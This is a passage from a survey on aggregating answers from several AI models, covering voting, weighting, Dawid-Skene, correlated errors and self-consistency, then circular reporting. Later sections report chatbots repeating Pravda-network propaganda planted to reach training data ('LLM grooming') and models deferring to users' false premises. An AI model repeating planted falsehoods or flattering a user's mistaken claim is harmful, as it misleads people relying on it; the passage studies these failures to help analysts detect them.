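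Naik's table of outcomes lists 19 correct and 14 incorrect items among those rejected. That would make 62 correct items in total, but the paper gives 57 elsewhere. Swapping the two counts removes the conflict and matches the paper's other scores, so the panel probably rejected 14 correct items and 19 incorrect ones. A more serious weakness is that one of the three models checking the questions had also written them, so its approval was weaker evidence than the others'. The study used only 78 items and models that developers have since replaced, so its result is mainly of historical interest.

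In a more recent comparison, Saldivar and Slivinski tested their system, Theoria, against Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. Theoria rewrites an answer as a series of small steps, each justified by a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem, and has AI models check every step. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 each gave whole answers a confidence score. The answers came from an AI solver with web search, which got 83.8% of 185 expert-level problems right. Theoria accepted 105 answers, so the researchers also accepted the 105 that each scoring model rated highest, to compare the methods at equal coverage.

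| Which methods must accept the answer | Answers accepted | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria | 105 | 91.4% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus | 105 | 92.4% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 93.3% | 56.8% |
| Theoria and Claude Opus | 77 | 96.1% | 41.6% |
| Theoria and GPT-5.5 | 86 | 95.3% | 46.5% |
| All three | 67 | 97.0% | 36.2% |
| At least two of the three | 109 | 93.6% | 58.9% |
| Any one of the three | 140 | 89.3% | 75.7% |

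Requiring Theoria and one other method to agree raised precision to 95–96%, with coverage of 42–47%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the agreement itself. Claude Opus would probably also have done better than 92.4% if the researchers had accepted only its 77 most confident answers, but they don't report that comparison. They also calculated the combined results afterwards from existing predictions, and the differences rest on few errors, with three among the 77 agreed answers and seven to nine for each method alone. When four AI judges reviewed the nine answers on which Theoria differed from the answer key, six remained ambiguous. All three methods erred on the same two problems, and no rule based on agreement could have caught those errors.

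### Weighting models by accuracy

If the analyst knows how accurate each model is, the better ones can count for more. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the best weights for yes-or-no questions when errors are independent. A model with accuracy p gets the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

The weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, so adding weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds by the ratios. A model that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

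A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and a model at 70% gets 0.85. Two models at 70% have a combined weight of 1.69, so the stronger model outvotes them. Starting from even odds, though, its answer has only a 62% chance of being right, and if a third model at 70% gave the same answer as the other two, the three would outvote it.

The result reverses on a question with more possible answers. Suppose there are five possible months, and each model spreads its mistakes evenly over the four wrong ones. If the model at 90% says March and the two at 70% both say April, April is the better answer, with a probability of about 69%, because two models making independent mistakes would seldom pick the same wrong month.

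*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that equal votes are best when the models are equally accurate. It also shows that one model should decide alone only if its weight is at least as large as all the others' together. The analyst has to estimate the weights, often from a small test. A model that is right on 45 of 50 test claims has a measured accuracy of 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. At 79%, its weight would be 1.3, too little to outvote two models that are each 70% accurate. *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (2026) found that weighting alone made little difference on 200 samples.

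Weights based on a model's stated confidence can be set without testing the model, but they can be unreliable. Lenz's models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, and their alpha for confidence was only 0.44, so a 9 from one model did not mean the same as a 9 from another.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Sometimes the analyst has many labelled claims but no record of each model's accuracy. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an algorithm in 1979 that estimates the accuracies and the correct labels together. It works in rounds:

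1. Make a first guess at the correct label for each claim, usually from the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate a table of error rates for each model. The table gives the probability of each answer when the claim is true and when it is false.
3. Use the tables to calculate, for each claim, the probability that it is true given the answers it received.
4. Estimate the tables again, using these probabilities in place of the first guesses.
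5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

As an example of step 3, suppose that 70% of claims are true. Model A labels 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones "supported", and model B does so for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A labels one claim "supported" and B labels it "unsupported". The probability that the claim is true and gets these labels is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.126. The probability that it is false and gets them is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.108. The claim is therefore true with probability 0.126 / 0.234, or 54%, and step 4 counts it as 0.54 of a true claim and 0.46 of a false one. The tables show that A labels too many false claims "supported", which a single accuracy figure would not show.

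Multiplying the two models' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is known. When several models make the same mistake, the algorithm counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy and lowers its rating of the model that disagrees, even if that model is right.

Two models are also too few unless a person supplies some correct labels. With two possible answers, the data from two models contain three independent numbers, but the algorithm has to estimate five: the share of true claims and two error rates for each model. With three models, the data contain seven independent numbers and the algorithm has to estimate seven. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two AI classifiers and used 400 human labels to anchor the estimates.

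How well Dawid-Skene performs depends on whether the labellers' errors are independent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve labellers whose errors were independent by design, including two who were usually wrong, and Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote by six to seven percentage points. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) chose a simple majority vote for its eleven models, partly because earlier studies had found it better than Dawid-Skene for ten to twenty fairly accurate labellers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene or a similar method when kappa between models is below 0.4, when one model seems to have a consistent bias, or when some items are much harder than others.

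The algorithm's probabilities need particular caution. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) had eleven models, all but one with fewer than 10 billion parameters, judge for 800 pairs of statements whether one follows from the other. They measured the average gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were correct. For Dawid-Skene the gap was 8.9 percentage points, mostly because the probabilities were too high. Reading the share of votes as a probability gave a gap of 1.5 points. With human labellers on the same pairs, Dawid-Skene had the smaller gap, at 6.8 points compared with 16.9 for vote shares, which were too low.

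Singer and colleagues prove that this calculation is perfectly calibrated when it uses the correct error rates and the errors are independent, so the overconfidence must come from wrong error-rate estimates, dependent errors or both. They propose averaging the outputs of the two methods and then rescaling the result against items with known answers. Across 39 sets of human labels, this cut the average gap for vote shares from 12.0 to 8.5 points.

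An analyst with one finding and three claims has far too little data for Dawid-Skene. The method suits work such as labelling several hundred shipping records, where each model gives enough answers to reveal a pattern in its errors.

### Trained consensus models

When correct answers are available for many past questions, an analyst can train a separate program to choose among the models' answers. Kallem did this with three small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, on four public benchmarks. The program's inputs included how similar the answers were, each model's stated confidence and how well each model had done on that benchmark. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it picked a correct answer on 60.3% of the test questions. A majority vote scored 52.2%, lower than the best single model's 55.6%.

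In a simpler version of the program, removing the measurements of similarity between answers lowered the score by 5.1 points, more than removing any other group of measurements. These results need repeating before anyone relies on them. Kallem reports sampling 1,000 questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA, which has only 817. The program also needs retraining whenever one of the models changes.

Douven trained a simpler formula, a weighted sum of the 15 models' probabilities, on 160 older Manifold questions and tested it on the 94 newer ones. The trained formula had a Brier score of 0.241, and the plain average of the models had 0.313. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so on these questions the plain average did worse than that and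 the trained formula did only slightly better. The gain was also uneven, since the formula came closer to the outcome than the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions.

The learned weights tended to be larger for models whose errors overlapped less with the other models' errors, and they had almost no relation to a model's individual accuracy. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights.

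### Combining numerical estimates

For quantities such as a factory's yearly output, the analyst can take the mean or the median of the models' estimates. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) tested both methods by having GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL 72B and Llama 3.2 11B look at photographs and estimate the weights of 100 people and 100 small objects and the prices of 100 products. The median did better than the mean because one extreme estimate can shift the mean a lot. On average across the tests, the median of the three models' estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses.

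Some of that advantage is automatic, since the median of three guesses can never be the furthest from the truth. The paper's abstract says that the panel outperformed every single model, but its results section reports that individual models sometimes had lower errors. Still, no one model was best throughout, so the median is a reasonable choice for an analyst who doesn't know which model to trust. The estimates could still be poor. When the models had only a photograph of the product, the panel's average error on prices was 88% of the true price. Adding the product's title roughly halved the error, to 45%.

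The mean is sometimes a better choice than the median. On Douven's 94 questions, where the estimates were probabilities between 0 and 1 and so could not include extreme outliers, the mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343 (lower is better).

Asking one model many times is a poor substitute for asking several. Talebirad and colleagues found no significant benefit from repeated answers at different levels of randomness, and Fortuna and Bertalanič measured only a tiny gain from averaging thirty answers. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) also compares repeated sampling with mixed panels, but on only eight estimation tasks, too few to show which kinds of question benefit. If only one model is available, asking it for estimates based on different premises may be worth trying. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite a 2009 study of people in which averaging a person's two estimates helped more when the person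 had reconsidered the question from a different premise. For the factory, an analyst could ask for one estimate based on its electricity use and another based on the number of lorries leaving the site.

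## Why different models make the same mistake

Researchers have measured how often models from different developers make the same mistakes by giving many models questions with known answers.

### How often two wrong models agree

Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so their overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions.

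On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, the average pair chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

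Some pairs of models were nearly duplicates. When two of Meta's Llama models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one seems to be built on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An analyst who put both on a panel because they came from different companies would in effect have counted one model twice.

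Models can also tend to be wrong on the same questions, which the 60% figure doesn't measure. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they pick the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, that rises to 3.6%. If their errors also tend to fall on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.4, it rises to 8.1%.

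In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed a more detailed measure of similarity between models. According to Kim and colleagues, it adjusts for the models' accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities that each model gives to all the options. These probabilities can show similarity that comparing only top answers would miss. If one model gives March a probability of 0.55 and April 0.45, and another gives the reverse, their top answers differ, but answers sampled from the two would match about half the time. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

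Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to an analyst's work than exam questions are. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. They then measured the difference between each model's rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a person rated a good résumé too low, every model that rated it fairly would seem to have rated it too high.

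### What the overlap does to a vote

Kohli's test of nine models also shows how much shared errors weaken a panel. The models, from seven families, were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On the main dataset, MNLI, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The factory's lights were on all night" neither implies nor contradicts "The factory made batteries that night."

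The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. Kohli estimated each model's pattern of mistakes and simulated votes in which the models erred independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, roughly 22 percentage points more than the real one.

The nine models tended to make errors on the same items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, with each model's error rate as measured, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of the 51 items, all nine chose the same wrong label, so only 290 of the 319 unanimous verdicts were correct.

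Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where a model chooses the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority right | Best single model right | Majority right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
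| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Changing the prompt did not help much. Rewording it, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the panel with 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes on MNLI. Asking the models to reason step by step was slightly worse, giving 1.94 effective votes and a majority that was right 69.2% of the time. Better methods of combining the votes did not recover the loss either. Weighting the models by accuracy raised the score on MNLI to 72.2%, and Dawid-Skene lowered it to 70.7%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped more than either method, raising the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points.

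Whether an answer counts as an error on these datasets depends partly on how the correct label is defined. The correct label for each item is the one that most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli sampled equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement. At least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On the rest, nine models that share a "wrong" answer may have chosen the same answer as a large minority of annotators. But disputed labels can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer items.

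Kohli also reports that people's errors are more independent than models' errors, with people providing 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset. This comparison is weak because Kohli simulated panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100, rather than following individual annotators. The pool's most common label is correct by definition, so the annotators as a group can never be wrong. Real reviewers who trained together or read the same newspapers might make the same errors much more often.

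### Asking one model again

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging one model's repeated answers barely reduces its error. Repetition might still show which answers to trust, however. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested how far an analyst can trust an answer that a model keeps repeating. The data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who asked three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family questions 50 times each. Ding then calculated self-consistency, the share of a model's repeated answers that match its most frequent answer.

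One set of questions was GPQA Diamond, a hard science test with four options per question. GPT-4.1 had a self-consistency of at least 80% on 77% of the results, and its most frequent answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. It was wrong on 52% of all results, so keeping only its most consistent answers lowered the error rate by just four percentage points.

| Model | Wrong overall | Results with self-consistency of 80% or more | Wrong among those |
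|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model repeated itself most and was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini. Ding suggested that training on human ratings can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this explanation.

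The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore reran 48 questions with versions dated April 2025. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent. Developers have since released much stronger models, and the main test did not include models trained to reason before answering, so the 48% is not an estimate of the current error rate.

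Self-consistency predicted correctness better on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Its rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions (0 would mean no correlation, and 1 that more consistent answers were always more likely to be right). This fits the earlier point that agreement should count for more when there are many possible wrong answers.

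Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked whether paying for more answers makes the result more truthful when nobody can check it automatically. They tested five open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered every question 25 times, which costs 25 times as much as asking once. The abstract counts five benchmarks, but the polling results cover these four:

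- 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions
- 100 reading questions from BoolQ
- 100 everyday scenarios from Com2Sense, which either make sense or don't
- 100 questions about future events from a set called Predict-the-Future

Voting did not consistently improve on a single answer across the benchmarks. On BoolQ, GPT-OSS-20B gained the most, with accuracy rising from 74.0% to 79.9%, while three of the other models barely changed. On the exam questions, the models' single answers were right 10% to 28% of the time and their majority votes 9% to 29%. Coin tosses would have been right about half the time, so the models favored the wrong answer. The choice of questions probably explains part of this, since the exam is meant to defeat AI models.

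Voting changes accuracy so little because a model usually gives the same answer each time it is asked a question. If it is always right on 74 questions and always wrong on 26, a single run and a vote over 25 runs both score 74%. Voting can improve accuracy only on questions where the model's answers vary, and it lowers accuracy on some of those. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that raising the randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most frequent answer in at most 6.6% of cases on average.

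Researchers tried a rule designed to find a knowledgeable minority. Each model answers and predicts how the others will answer, and the rule picks whichever answer is more popular than predicted. Suppose 80% of respondents name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they predicted that 92% would. "Not Philadelphia" gets 20% of the vote instead of the expected 8%, so the rule picks it, which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works when the people who know the answer also know that others will get it wrong. The language models did not reliably divide this way. They were good at predicting what other models would answer, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to whether an answer was true.

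*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* is almost certainly the later version of *Consensus is Not Verification*. Stanford AI Lab (2026) lists the earlier title and its seven authors among the papers accepted for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026. The conference's page lists the later title, with a summary that describes the same question and result. One of the seven, Jessica Chudnovsky, calls that paper "our" conference paper in a post shared by Stanford AI Lab.

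### Whether a different developer helps

The usual advice for avoiding shared errors is to choose models from different developers. This helps a little, but accuracy has a larger effect. When two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a pair contributes to this agreement when the other features stay the same. On Helm, coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points. Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 60% for two average models.

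On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes many models built from the same few designs, shared origins mattered more. Coming from the same company added 6.6 points and having the same base architecture added 7.6, while the equivalent increase in accuracy added about five.

Kohli's panel included two OpenAI models and two Meta models. On MNLI, the errors within each of these pairs had a correlation of 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different families. The three highest correlations were all between families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. The lowest correlation was 0.16, so choosing the right pair can make a real difference, but the developers' names do not show which pair to choose.

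Choosing the best model from each developer can produce a panel whose errors overlap more. Kohli cut a panel from nine models to seven this way, and the seven had 1.93 effective votes. The smaller panel size alone should have reduced the number only to about 2.09, so the selected models overlapped more than the full nine did. The best models made fewer separate mistakes, and their remaining errors were on the same hard items.

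Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, in a small exploratory check separate from the main test of self-consistency. The check used ten answers per question instead of 50, and Ding could not control the randomness of the Claude models. The two sets of runs had 46 questions in common, and Ding looked at those that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got wrong.

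| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's tendency to pick certain answer letters. Haiku and Sonnet matched GPT-4.1 clearly more often than chance. Opus did too, but with only 12 questions the difference could be luck. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate for any pair, but they show the same tendency as the much larger leaderboard data.

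### Why the errors coincide

The simplest explanation is that some questions are hard for nearly everyone, so models fail on them together even if they have nothing else in common. Kohli controlled for difficulty by sorting items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and simulating the independent votes separately in each group. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten groups. In another test, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, and the average correlation between models fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

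The control measures only what people find hard. A sentence with two negations may give most readers no trouble and still confuse every model, and Kohli's method would count those failures as unexplained overlap. So the result rules out human difficulty as the main cause, but not difficulty particular to language models.

Some wrong answers are also more attractive than others. Kim and colleagues' baseline of one third assumes that all three wrong options on Helm are equally tempting, but exam writers try to include the mistake that a careless candidate would make. If one wrong option drew 60% of all mistakes and the other two drew 20% each, two unrelated models that both answered wrongly would match 44% of the time. For them to match 60% of the time, as observed, one option would have to draw about three-quarters of the mistakes on every question. That seems high for an average, but tempting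 options could still account for much of the overlap. A widely copied mistake in the news can be just as tempting.

Models can favor an answer because of its position in the list. Ding reordered the options of 48 science questions and asked the models again. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though the falls are uncertain with so few questions. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Part of what looked like a steady opinion was therefore a preference for certain letters, and models that share such a preference will agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Asking the question without listing options avoids this.

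If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer a question correctly will appear to have made the same mistake. Ding mentions one question that every model in the comparison answered with D, although the key gives B, and warns that some of the test's questions may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

Errors in the answer key could also help explain why better models seem to share more errors. Suppose a four-option test has the wrong answer marked as correct on 3% of its questions, and the models' real errors are independent. Two models that each give the true answer 60% of the time would choose the same option on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that give the true answer 90% of the time, that figure would be about 73%, because the key is wrong on most of the questions where both are marked wrong. Key errors may not explain the whole trend, but even a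 few of them exaggerate it.

The remaining explanations are shared training text and similar training methods. These studies offer only indirect evidence for shared text, since none compares the models' training text. Kim and colleagues found that models with a shared architecture also share more errors, which suggests that design matters too.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models random strings of characters and asked for random-looking answers, so there were no correct answers to know. Different models' outputs were still correlated, and the researchers conclude that this comes from shared tendencies rather than shared knowledge. The test shows that such tendencies exist, but two models might both favour the same letter when asked for a random one and still have separate reasons for getting a factory's opening date wrong. How much shared tendencies and shared knowledge each contribute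 to factual errors remains unknown.

### Why panels can still be useful

A panel still protects against choosing a bad model, even if it adds little to the best one. On MNLI, the majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right 72.0% of the time, while a model picked at random from the nine would have been right 67.5% of the time on average. Kohli also cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, which found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large ones across six datasets.

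The best model in a panel is often hard to identify beforehand. Qwen3-32B led on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI, although both datasets involve the same kind of task. Kohli could identify the best model only because the correct answers were available. An analyst with a new question doesn't have those answers, so comparing a panel with its best member is a little unfair to the panel.

An analyst who can test the models on similar work is in a better position. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of 305 multiple-choice questions correctly, and the weakest answered 57.7% correctly.

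Models that did well on the multiple-choice questions also tended to do well when they had to write their answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two scores. However, the written answers were less accurate. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. A quick multiple-choice test can therefore help an analyst decide which models to use, but it will make them look more reliable at writing findings than they are.

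Agreement also remains useful for deciding which answers to check first. In Kohli's study, the models' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but when at least one model dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Learning that a vote was unanimous made the odds that the majority was right about four times higher. A reviewer with limited time would find many more mistakes per hour by checking the answers on which the models disagreed.

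Ding's results support the same modest use. Self-consistency correlated positively with correctness for every model and test, though sometimes weakly. It can also save money. In a simulation, stopping once the answers had settled reduced the average number of answers per question from 50 to 19.8, with the same error rate.

Sending the doubtful questions to a larger model worked less well. Ding simulated a system that passed questions to a larger GPT-4.1 model when a smaller one gave inconsistent answers. At best it was right 36% of the time on the science test, while GPT-4.1-mini alone was right 40% of the time. The largest model gave firmer answers to the hard questions, but they were no more accurate. Low agreement can show that a question needs another look, but a second look helps only if it uses better evidence or a model with a better record on that kind of question.

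## Agreement that comes from a shared or planted source

Circular reporting, in which several reports go back to one source, misled intelligence services long before AI models existed.

### One informant, almost a hundred reports

One well-documented case is the claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories. It came mainly from an Iraqi code-named Curveball, who appeared in a German refugee centre in 1999, according to the National Security Archive. German intelligence controlled access to him and passed his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a Pentagon service. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated "almost 100 reports" from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The CIA never had direct access to him.

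In October 2002, a joint estimate by US intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had biological weapons. The agencies had previously said only that it could have them. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in March 2005, found that a claim about mobile laboratories was instrumental in this change, and that the estimate based the claim primarily on a source code-named Curveball. He later proved to be a fabricator. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no evidence of mobile production facilities.

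In findings reproduced by OnTheIssues, the commission said the DIA did not even try to validate Curveball's reporting and called this "a major failure in operational tradecraft". It also found that signs of trouble had appeared well before the estimate.

A hundred reports from one man can add detail and fit together, but that shows only that his story was consistent. His account also passed through two services in two countries, but neither had seen the laboratories. Similarly, when a panel of AI models all read the same page, their agreement does not independently confirm what the page says.

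### How a panel repeats one source

Models that search the web may find different pages with copies of the same article. This is harder to notice than when they all find the same page, because the citations differ. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it.

A fake video bearing the logo of the French magazine Le Point claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, tested Anthropic's Claude in April 2026 for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Claude presented the magazine's report as real and cited a site from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. In July, Meta AI also attributed the claim to Le Point, mentioning only in the sixth paragraph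 that it had found no official confirmation, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). An analyst who consulted both would have seen two companies' models agree about a report that Le Point never published. Searching the magazine's website would have given the analyst reason to doubt it.

A majority vote offers little protection if enough models find the same false story. The Decoder reported that six of ten chatbots repeated a fabricated claim from the Pravda network about the speaker of Moldova's parliament. The six came from different companies.

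One case cannot show how often this happens. If ten chatbots each independently repeated a third of all false claims, six or more would still repeat about 8% of those claims. Most published tests give average rates, which do not show how often the models fail together.

### Questions that contain their answer

Sometimes the shared source is the analyst's own prompt. If an analyst asks five models "Why did the factory resume production in March?", five answers that mention March may only be repeating the question.

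*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compared how models respond to a false statement when the user asks them to verify it and when the user asserts it while asking for information. Models contradicted the error less often in the second case, even when they could recognise it in the first. The gap was smaller for Qwen 3.5 models than for the others. When models did correct a user, they often mixed agreement with correction, which made the correction easy to miss. They also challenged a statement less often when the user attributed it to a textbook than when they attributed it to a friend. An analyst who writes "the ministry has confirmed that" may therefore get less resistance than one who doesn't mention the ministry.

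In The Cipher Brief, three former intelligence officers compare a model that affirms its user's views to a human source who has learned what the case officer wants to hear. They cite a *Science* study of eleven models in which this behaviour was widespread, even when the users' views were inaccurate.

Slanted questions can also change which documents a model finds. For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, and biased questions made this more likely. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) studied AI answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that 80% of answers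 to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights. The two questions differ in subject as well as tone, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

Models do reject some false premises. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six pointed out that the premise was false.

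The analyst can test the factory finding by asking each model, in a new session, whether production resumed in May. A model that said yes to March and now says yes to May is repeating the month in the question, and the analyst should discard both answers. The neutral version, "When, if at all, did the factory resume production?", doesn't suggest a month.

### The Pravda network

The French agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network in February 2024, when the network had more than 190 websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to reach AI training data more than human readers. The paper describes a model whose developers filtered the network out of their training data. NewsGuard counted 6.3 million articles from the network in 2025. Researchers use the term LLM grooming for publishing material in the hope that language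 models will absorb or retrieve it.

Much of this material is copied. According to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the sources on the network's German site were Telegram channels, some of them belonging to Russian state media. A page on one of these sites is therefore seldom the original source of a claim, and ten pages repeating the claim may provide no more evidence than one.

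Concern about chatbots grew after NewsGuard audited ten of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, in March 2025. NewsGuard tested them on 15 false narratives from the network. *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the narratives in 33% of cases.

Marchl and colleagues' audit of Claude in April 2026 included 20 questions about pro-Kremlin falsehoods, worded as typical users might ask them. Claude repeated the falsehood in three answers, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. NewsGuard called this a sharp increase, because Claude had cited such media in 4% of its answers to similar questions in seven earlier audits. But with three failures in 20, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, and the questions change between audits.

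NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for eleven chatbots tested in January 2026. This covers false claims in the news generally, so it does not measure the network's influence.

### How common the problem is

Other studies have found much lower or much higher rates. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, collected 416 answers to 13 English prompts on one day in April 2025. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported on a study by the British think tank Demos. The study covered 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), and used claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner Group. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026),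 the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked only about topics that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media barely cover.

| Study | Models | Questions | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims | Answers supporting the false claim | 5% |
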